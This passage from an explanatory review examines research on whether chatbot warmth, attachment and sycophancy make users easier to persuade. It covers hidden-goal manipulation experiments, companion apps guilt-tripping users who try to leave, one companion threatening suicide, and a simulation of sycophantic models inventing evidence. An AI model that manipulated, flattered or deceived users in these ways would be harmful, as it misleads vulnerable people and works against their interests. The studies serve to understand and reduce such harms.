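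A hidden goal therefore had a large effect, and the tactics had no detectable further effect. The tactics were mostly pleasant. In the personal decisions, 46% of the third chatbot's replies used what Sabour and colleagues call pleasure induction, while only 5% used guilt. The tactics may even have made the chatbot's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial group, 29% of people who had talked to the third chatbot mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who had talked to the chatbot with only a hidden goal.

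But the chatbot without a list of tactics could still flatter and charm people. The experiment therefore shows that explicit instructions to use psychology made little difference to people's choices, but not that charm itself made little difference.

People were also harder to steer in personal decisions than in financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust a computer's apparent objectivity about money but rely on their own intuition about emotional matters. If so, a chatbot could more easily persuade someone to make a bad purchase than to leave a marriage, at least until they trusted it on personal matters. However, this comparison is uncertain because the options in the two kinds of decision were so different.

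In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. In most conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden goal, sometimes harmful and sometimes beneficial, and used tactics drawn at random from a list that included flattery, guilt and pity.

One possible question came close to companionship. The participant told the chatbot that they were lonely and had no one to talk to, and the chatbot's harmful goal would be to make them more dependent on it. But the conversations lasted only five to ten exchanges.

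Participants' beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, but in both directions, and the typical change was close to zero. A harmful goal roughly doubled the odds that someone's belief would move in the harmful direction (odds ratio 2.01). The paper describes people as "twice as likely" to shift, but the share who shifted that way must have less than doubled.

Shen and colleagues then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation to the conversations. Nearly all the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. The best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. A chatbot can apparently change someone's mind with advice that looks harmless, and its obvious flattery can have no effect. This is evidence against recognisable emotional tactics being the main cause of persuasion, but it isn't direct evidence that information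 was the cause.

Whether people know the chatbot's goal may matter more. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* and found that beliefs shifted 78% less when an interface revealed the chatbot's tactics and hidden goal during the conversation.

### How far the results apply to love

These experiments show fairly convincingly that a chatbot doesn't need affection to change people's opinions or obtain small sums of money. It can do so in minutes with people who have no reason to care about it. This is evidence against the view that a chatbot's influence depends entirely on emotional bonds.

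But affection could still make a chatbot much more persuasive, even if it can persuade people without it. These experiments can't show whether it does, because they didn't compare people who were attached to a chatbot with people who weren't. If attached users check a chatbot's claims less carefully, affection would make the information it gives them more persuasive.

Emotional pressure may also work differently between strangers. A chatbot that says "I'd be so disappointed in you" can make a person feel guilty only if they care about disappointing it. A participant who met it ten minutes ago may find the message odd or pushy. This could be why appeals to guilt were associated with less change in the DeepMind study, so the same words could have the opposite effect on someone in love.

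Some romantic requests involve almost no information. The Character.AI persona that asked Sewell Setzer to stay faithful didn't need to convince him of any fact. Counting checkable claims explains little about why someone makes a promise out of love, though it can help explain how someone comes to support a policy or trust an investment.

Larger experiments like these would still have low stakes. Participants risked a bonus of a few pounds or made imaginary choices, and Akbulut and colleagues note that it would be unethical to cause real harm in order to study it. Researchers can't ask someone to give up their savings for a chatbot the way they can ask them to give up £1.

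The DeepMind results are also a reason not to assume that findings about politics or money apply to relationships. The same model, with the same kind of instructions, was very effective in finance but had little effect in health, so success in one area poorly predicted success in another. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the areas that may still need study.

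## Whether attachment adds influence

To find out whether a bond with a chatbot makes people do more of what it asks, researchers need to create the bond in some people but not others, then have the chatbot ask both groups for the same thing. They have done the first part fairly well, but most of the evidence on the second comes from small requests made by chatbots that people had just met.

### Creating attachment in an experiment

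*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. The people who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The trial also didn't test whether anyone did what ChatGPT asked.

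*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that controlled how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers. The researchers had several models write thousands of conversations, each with two alternative replies. One was formal and detached, while the other sought a relationship through humour, expressions of feeling, personal disclosures or claims of lived experience.

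From these pairs they trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations at one middle layer makes the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it makes the second kind more likely. During the trial, they multiplied the vector by a dose, λ:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The model, Llama-3.1-70B, behaved as usual at a steering strength (λ) of 0, was very warm at +1, and was very cold at −1. The researchers used steering instead of instructing the model to be friendly because a user can undo an instruction by asking for a different tone. When simulated users did this, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

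In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five doses between −1 and +1, and assigned them to discuss either personal matters or government policy. The table shows how many points higher people with a warm version scored than people with a cold one, on scales from 0 to 100.

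| Outcome | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Relying on it for advice or wanting to discuss problems with it | 2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

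Because the researchers assigned the doses at random, this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can cause some attachment, even in people who weren't looking for a companion. The effects are modest, and they would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had used an ordinary chatbot instead of one that was colder than usual.

#### Too much warmth

Attachment rose with the dose until about λ = +0.5 and was lower at +1, so the most effusive version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. The wish for future companionship followed the same curve. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of about 0.28, which is fairly close to the dose at which attachment peaked.

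The curve comes from a general sample of adults, most of whom had not used AI for companionship in the past year. People who choose a romantic companion may prefer a higher dose.

#### Wanting it more and liking it less

Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same period, people using the warm versions became sadder about each week's conversations ending. The 5.8-point rise in the wish for future companionship appeared only after a month of use. A separate group who talked to the model just once showed no detectable effect a month later.

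Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would follow this pattern. This could add to a chatbot's influence, because people who enjoy it less may still go back to it and keep hearing its suggestions.

The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness or emotional health. This makes it more plausible that some of the heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were lonely to begin with. But participants in the steering trial used the chatbot for only ten minutes a day, so the trial can't rule out harm from spending whole evenings with one.

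#### The goodbye test

People may report sadness because they think the researchers expect it, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye gave up some of their own time.

Altogether, 44% of participants said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness about losing the chatbot than those who left without doing so (65.6 against 35.9). Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm version. But on average, people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones (p = 0.387), because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them may have had a different motive, since 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% of those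 who said goodbye to the other versions.

The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies. This test supports the survey results only weakly. It also measures what people will do out of feeling for a chatbot, rather than whether they will do what it asks.

### Signs of influence in the steering trial

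The reliance score in the table comes closest to measuring whether people followed advice. It combines two statements: that the participant wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, and that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Warmth raised the score by 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters instead of policy raised it by 8.6. That may be because a conversation about a difficult boss produces advice a person can use the next day, and a debate about taxes usually doesn't. Neither figure shows whether anyone took advice they would otherwise have rejected.

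After a month, participants who used warm versions were 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI really is conscious or has feelings, though most still thought otherwise. A single session had no such effect. This suggests that an affectionate chatbot can change a belief about AI in general, but affection may not be the cause. The warm versions talked about feelings and experiences as if they had them, and some people may have found this convincing.

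Kirk and colleagues also had the chatbot make a direct request. Every week, participants discussed with it whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. In other weekly tasks they discussed moral dilemmas and whether they would continue with the study. The researchers left the results of all three tasks for a separate paper. Those results could be the best evidence yet on whether attachment makes people comply.

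Even so, if people donated more often with the warm versions, there would be at least two possible explanations besides attachment. A warm version would also ask for the donation warmly, and that tone alone might persuade people to give. If the warm versions' advantage grew from the first week to the fourth, attachment would be a more likely cause. Steering for warmth also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though the trial used a narrower range. People might give more when asked by a chatbot that agrees with them, whether or not they have grown fond of it.

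### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps already make emotional appeals to users not to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI, responded to 1,200 farewells. In 43% of cases, the reply used one of six emotional tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others offered a reason to stay, such as a selfie the companion had supposedly taken that day.

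GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, and each farewell came after only four exchanges. The apps therefore used emotional pressure after very little interaction with the user. De Freitas and colleagues also included Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, because they expected it not to use such pressure.

Apps don't get this opportunity in every conversation. In records from three chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell such as "bye" or "gtg". The share was above half in some of the longest conversations, so the users who spend the most time with a companion are also the most likely to say goodbye.

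The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who got emotional replies chatted up to 14 times as much as those who got plain ones. Most people do very little after saying goodbye, so even a fourteenfold increase can amount to only a few messages. As a hypothetical example, if people who got a plain reply sent an average of 0.1 more messages, a fourteenfold increase would bring the average to 1.4.

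The analysis pointed to curiosity and anger at being pressured, rather than enjoyment, as the reasons people stayed. A curious person might stay to see the selfie, and an annoyed one might write back "I said I'm leaving." The participants were chatting with a companion in an experiment, not one they had loved for months, so the results show that emotional pressure can prolong a conversation without much attachment, but not how much stronger the pressure would be with it.

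#### Companions in long relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed these users to keep talking, claimed to need their care, begged for love and started sexual exchanges that users didn't want. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

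A threat like that depends on the user caring about the companion, so an experiment with strangers would probably underestimate its effect. The chats are good evidence of what real companions write. But Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, and people with a dramatic story may be more likely to post, so we can't tell from this sample how often companions make such threats or how often users give in. The sample included people whose relationships were over, so the pressure doesn't always keep users from leaving.

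Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed a larger set of 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Replika and Character.AI, excluding pure role play. They looked for signs of excessive emotional reliance, such as difficulty stopping or leaving important judgements to the chatbot. They found at least one sign in 72 conversations (63.2%) and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). So at least 60 of the 72 conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no visible harm.

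Some harm may have gone unmentioned in the chats. Many of the relationships may also have been short. Among the 63 donors whose records had usable dates, half had chat histories that covered less than about two and a half hours. The conversations are therefore a poor guide to what happens after a year.

### Why a longer chat is weak evidence of influence

Researchers can easily measure how long people keep chatting, but that is weak evidence of whether they would hand over money or hurt someone. Chatting for another few minutes takes almost no effort, and the user can stop at any time. Someone who sends money will still notice the loss the next day, and before paying they may also have time to become suspicious or ask a friend.

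People can also continue a conversation because they are resisting the chatbot. An angry user who replies to a guilt-inducing message counts as more engaged, although the message has made them like the companion less. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, the tactics that prolonged conversations also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app. Needy or coercive language had the worst of these effects.

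People who talk longer with a chatbot also don't seem to rely on it more. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that longer conversations were associated with slightly less reliance on an assistant, though the relationship was weak (p = 0.049). Perhaps people who were already doubtful asked more questions.

Time spent talking could still matter indirectly. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that influence can build up with repeated contact and that a chatbot could use its rapport with someone to persuade them. This build-up is one reason she prefers trials with real people to automated tests of a chatbot's replies. But the length of a chat alone doesn't show whether influence has built up.

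### Advice from warm and neutral chatbots

Other experiments have varied a chatbot's warmth and measured whether people accepted its advice. Whether people accept advice is a better measure of influence than how long they chat, but people in these experiments had only brief contact with the chatbot, and none of the experiments involved romance.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. Each participant used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could also look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

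Participants agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's. How often they checked answers ranged from always to never, and depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots. This suggests that warmth can make people more likely to agree with a false claim, even when the truth is easy to look up. But each question was worth only 10p, and people may check more carefully when more is at stake.

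In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), 61 community health workers in rural India compared four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same advice in different styles. The workers preferred the one that told stories about other health workers, and often trusted it even when it was wrong. They were more likely to question bad advice from the one that sounded like the health department, which they liked least. The stories offered a sense of shared experience, but they may also have seemed like evidence that the advice had worked for someone else, so warmth alone may not explain the result.

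#### A null result

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, found no overall effect of warmth. Oleksa gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, such as whether a junior accountant should report her boss for misstating expenses. Participants marked each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, received advice from a chatbot, and could then change their answer. The chatbot was neutral, was warm, or spoke as if it and the user were solving the problem together.

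Oleksa measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (first answer − final answer) / (first answer − advice)

If someone starts at 40, the chatbot recommends 60, and they end at 50, they have moved halfway to the recommendation, so the weight is (40 − 50) / (40 − 60) = 0.5. The average weight was about 0.2, and the three groups didn't differ detectably.

This is weak evidence that warmth doesn't matter. Participants didn't rate the warm chatbot as noticeably warmer, so the experiment may not have varied warmth as intended. With about 36 people in each group, it could also have missed a small or moderate effect. Participants who were unsure of their first answer did follow the warm chatbot more than the neutral one. Oleksa found this in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment would need to confirm it, but it is plausible that warmth matters most to people who doubt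 their own judgement.

His pilot study also showed that a chatbot's influence can backfire. An early version refused to change its position, and in about 27% of trials people moved further away from its advice. One participant wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too."

#### Closeness and donations

*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to measuring a sacrifice. Participants talked to chatbots with different personalities and decided how much to donate to charity. Each extra point of closeness they felt to the chatbot was associated with a €1 larger donation.

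Closeness might have made people more generous, but generous people may also feel closer to a chatbot that is collecting for charity. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, people may also have rated the chatbot more favourably after deciding to give.

These experiments make it plausible that warmth slightly increases how readily people accept advice, especially when they are unsure, but they are far from showing that someone who loves a chatbot will make a sacrifice for it. The seven-day scam experiment combined repeated contact with a request, and more people complied with the chatbot than with the human. However, only 22 people completed it, and they thought the chatbot was a person.

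### The missing experiment

Researchers could turn the investment comparison suggested earlier into a safe trial. They would randomly assign people to several weeks of equally long chats with either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Participants would know it was a machine. The chatbot would then ask for something harmless that people would have a real reason to refuse, such as giving up £10 of the money they had earned or spending an unpaid hour copying out numbers.

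The steering trial suggests that the warm version should be moderately warm, because an extremely warm one produces less attachment. The researchers should also measure attachment before the request, so that if compliance didn't differ, they would know whether they had created a bond. People who already have an AI companion should be a separate group, because Hwang and colleagues found that earlier experience with a companion strongly affects how people see a new chatbot, even one not designed for companionship.

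The request would have the same wording for everyone, but half of each group could receive it from a chatbot they had never used. If the people who had spent a month with a warm chatbot complied more whichever chatbot made the request, the month might have made them more trusting or cheerful in general. If they complied more only when the request came from their own chatbot, the bond would be the better explanation. A third group, whose chatbot was cool in tone but often agreed with them, would help separate the effect of affection from that of sycophancy.

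#### How many people it would need

Suppose that 20% of people would do what the neutral chatbot asked, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30% with the warm one. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The part in square brackets reflects how much the results would vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a smaller difference requires many more people.

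That makes about 580 people in two groups. In the steering trial, 91% of the people who started treatment finished it, and at that rate the researchers would need to start with about 640. For a 90% chance of detecting the rise, they would need about 780 people to finish. If they added an unfamiliar chatbot, they would need about 2,300 people, roughly four times as many as in the two-group version, to detect a ten-point difference between its effect and that of a person's own chatbot.

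These numbers are realistic, since Kirk and colleagues had about 800 people with warm versions and 800 with cold ones, enough to detect a rise from 20% to about 26%. The harder problem is that a month of short conversations would make few people fall in love. If one person in 20 became deeply attached and every one of them complied, while everyone else behaved like the neutral group, compliance would rise only from 20% to 24%. The researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group to detect that. A trial of 580 would probably miss it, even though attachment had ensured that those few people complied.

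## How flattery and agreement change beliefs and choices

An affectionate chatbot usually also agrees with its user, so some of the influence that seems to come from its affection may come from the agreement. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. A chatbot can be sycophantic in a cold tone, and researchers have tested the effects of sycophancy on people more directly than the effects of affection.

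### How training rewards agreement

Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's account of how it prepares a model for release. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal replies that people have written. In preference training, which comes next, a second program called a reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of replies and gives each reply a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

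P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she shouted at her sister and that her sister deserved it. The chatbot could say she was right to stand up for herself, or it could ask how her sister might have felt.

A scores 1.5 and B scores 1.0: P = 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62

A scores 3.0 and B scores 1.0: P = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This can exaggerate the raters' preferences. If 62% of raters prefer the agreeable reply, it gets the higher score, and a chatbot that always chose the higher-scoring reply would agree every time. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove the incentive to agree.

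A chatbot can become flattering even if nobody asks for flattery. People only need to like agreement slightly more than disagreement, and *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites evidence that they do, both in the feedback they give and in how much they use agreeable chatbots. Raters also can't check facts such as whether a user's sister deserved the way the user treated her, but they can tell at once which reply is nicer to read.

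### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company wanted to make the model more intuitive and helpful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update instead made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

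OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. OpenAI uses people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies in training, and said it had not fully accounted for how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt when the user read it, and someone who approves of advice to quit their job that night is unlikely to change the rating after a month without a salary.

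The GPT-4o update is the best-known real case of a company making a chatbot more sycophantic by training it on what users liked, and OpenAI itself identified that cause. But the update can't account for everything people have blamed on GPT-4o. Christian Faith Madison, whose family is suing OpenAI, had been using ChatGPT since December 2024, and the update was live for only a few days of her conversations. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

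### Warmer models make more mistakes

Freire and colleagues suggested that emotional dependence may magnify the harm from bad advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that making a chatbot warmer can also make its advice worse (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, 2026).

Researchers rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to be warmer, with more empathy, informal wording and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with checkable answers. In some versions of each question, the user also mentioned a feeling or a mistaken belief. The warm models were wrong more often, by the amounts shown in the table.

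| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the test, so an extra seven points is a substantial increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

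Agreement explains only part of the warm models' extra errors, because they also made more errors when the user hadn't expressed an opinion. The gap widened when users expressed sadness, which is worrying for companion chatbots because many people turn to them when they are unhappy. Messages in which the user expressed closeness to the model had no detectable extra effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the cause lies in human writing, where people who want to sound warm tend to avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to write warmly may learn to avoid contradiction too. To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the problem, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. The warm models scored nearly as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics,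 with one exception, and refused harmful requests about as often.

This training never used raters to compare replies, so a developer could stop rewarding agreement and still get a sycophantic chatbot by giving it a loving personality. The developer may not need to retrain the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reports that two models also made more errors when a system prompt told them to be warm. When the user stated a mistaken belief, errors rose by up to 12 points for one model and 14 for the other, though the effect was weaker and less consistent than with fine-tuning.

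These tests measured what models write, not what anyone believed after reading it. For that, researchers need human participants.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied quarrels, where there is often no fact to look up. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. On ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. (This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.)

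The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had decided the writer was in the wrong. A model that chose at random would do so about half the time, so the result doesn't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

When the models took a clear position on statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved 47% of the time. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly one in ten overall.

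The newest of the 11 models was GPT-5, and several were much older, so these rates are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

#### Three experiments

The researchers then tested how such approval affects people. In two experiments, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In a third, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences between those who received support and those who received criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

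| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they already had a view and knew things the chatbot didn't. But a one-point change after a single short conversation about a real conflict is still considerable.

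Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received criticism. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although these letters had no real recipient.

People rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and reported 6% to 9% more trust in the chatbot. In two of the experiments, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again. A company that trained its model on these ratings would be training it to side with the user.

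The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may help explain the results. Someone deciding whether to apologise needs to think about how the other person feels, and a chatbot that leaves this out makes the decision easier without saying anything false.

#### Support compared with criticism

These numbers come from comparing flattery with criticism, not with ordinary advice. In an earlier version of the paper, with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live chat. They told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap must come from the second chatbot's criticism, which also makes the preference for the first chatbot less surprising.

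A neutral chatbot would have been a better comparison, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that disagreed kindly or set out both sides might have worked instead. Compared with a balanced reply, flattery probably has a smaller effect than the table shows.

#### Friendly wording made no difference

In the first experiment, half the participants read replies in the warm, casual style of a close friend, and the rest read the same content in neutral, machine-like wording. The style had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair things, but whose side the reply took affected both.

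This fits with the studies in which emotional tactics added little to persuasion. It also changes why the warmth-training study matters. Affectionate wording may do little on its own to convince people, but training a model to use it can change what the model tells them. An attached user would then be talking to a chatbot that is more often wrong and more inclined to agree.

The participants had no history with the chatbot, though, and they might have cared more about its approval if they had.

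People trusted a reply less and thought it was worse when it was labelled as AI rather than human, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply's approval influenced their judgements. So a user who is sceptical of chatbots can still feel vindicated by one.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people stop listening to a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of the five, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others.

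In the third experiment, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The chatbot then argued for the wrong answer. When students had seen the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the chatbot with a good record changed their minds 67% of the time and the one with a bad record only 21%. When they had never seen the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%.

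The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance, since fewer than 100 students were in those two groups, so it doesn't show that being wrong made the chatbot more convincing. The figures do suggest that a record of errors gives people little protection if nobody points the errors out. Argument also mattered. The chatbot's conversations changed 42% of answers overall, while a bare message stating its answer changed 17%.

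In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants who had talked to the always-wrong chatbot rated it as incorrect more often than those with the always-right one did, so some seem to have noticed a problem. Yet the always-wrong chatbot had persuaded 89% of its users on the last question, compared with 90% for the always-right one. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, which presumably made it harder to resist.

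Companion chatbots mostly deal with subjects where users find out slowly, or never, whether the chatbot was right. A user who asks whether their partner understands them, or whether the chatbot loves them, won't see the correct answer afterwards. Even if the chatbot has been wrong for months, the user may have no more reason to doubt it than on the first day.

#### What flattery added

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success. In conversations where the chatbot disagreed with the participant, flattery had the strongest positive association. The odds of the participant changing their answer were 1.55 times as high when the chatbot flattered them, and 1.83 times as high after the researchers adjusted for other tactics. The chatbot was praising people while telling them they were wrong, so this flattery was distinct from agreement.

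The chatbot might praise people because they have already started to change their minds. To address this, the researchers ran a further analysis using only the chatbot's first message, and adjusted for features of what the participant had just written, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. The odds ratio rose to 2.49. This makes it less likely that the change of mind led to the praise, but the chatbot could still have responded to signs of an open mind that the adjustment missed. As with guilt in the DeepMind study, only an experiment that adds flattery at random would settle the question.

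A chatbot doesn't need flattery to change people's minds. For the fourth experiment, the researchers had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still won people over 83% of the time on the first question where they disagreed, while human persuaders managed 50%. The lower rate may also mean that OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to flatter, though the way a model talks when instructed to win an argument isn't a good guide to how it talks to someone who is lonely.

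### How ten echoes add up

Sycophancy can also work by repetition. Suppose a man thinks there is a small chance, with odds of 1 to 100, that he has discovered a new law of physics. He explains it to a chatbot, which agrees. He treats this as he might treat a physicist's opinion and doubles the odds. Over the next few weeks, the chatbot agrees nine more times, and he doubles the odds each time:

(1 / 100) × 2¹⁰ = 1,024 / 100 ≈ 10 to 1

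He has gone from about 1% sure to about 91% sure without learning anything about physics. He passed 50% at the seventh echo.

The mistake is in the doubling. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the chatbot is more likely to agree when he is right than when he is wrong:

new odds = old odds × (chance it agrees if he is right / chance it agrees if he is wrong)

If the chatbot would have agreed whether he was right or wrong, the fraction is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 100 however often it agrees. If it always agrees when he is right and nine times out of ten when he is wrong, the fraction is about 1.11, and ten agreements raise the odds to roughly 3 to 100. Even this overstates the evidence, because it counts the ten replies as independent opinions when they all come from the same model, which may also be responding to its own earlier praise.

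#### A model of an ideal reasoner

The man in this example reasons badly, but the ideal reasoner that Chandra and colleagues simulated can also be misled, because the chatbot supplies her with evidence as well as agreement. She is deciding between two possibilities, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to choose it.
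2. The chatbot privately finds two pieces of evidence. Each has a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. Some of the time it is impartial and picks one at random. The rest of the time it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if that means making it up.
4. The user adjusts her belief by the right amount for evidence from an impartial source.

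The researchers counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% confident in the false possibility within 100 rounds. Each item multiplies or divides the odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, so the user reaches that confidence once the items supporting the false possibility outnumber those against it by 12 (1.5¹² ≈ 130, and 99% confidence requires odds of 99 to 1).

Spirals almost never happened in simulations with a fully impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they happened in half of the simulations, because the user tended to settle on whichever opinion they stated first. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, spirals were detectably more common than with the impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that real models are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time.

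They also simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled people too, but less often. False evidence does more damage when it supports what the user already thinks, because each reply makes her more likely to state the same opinion again.

#### Why a warning only partly helps

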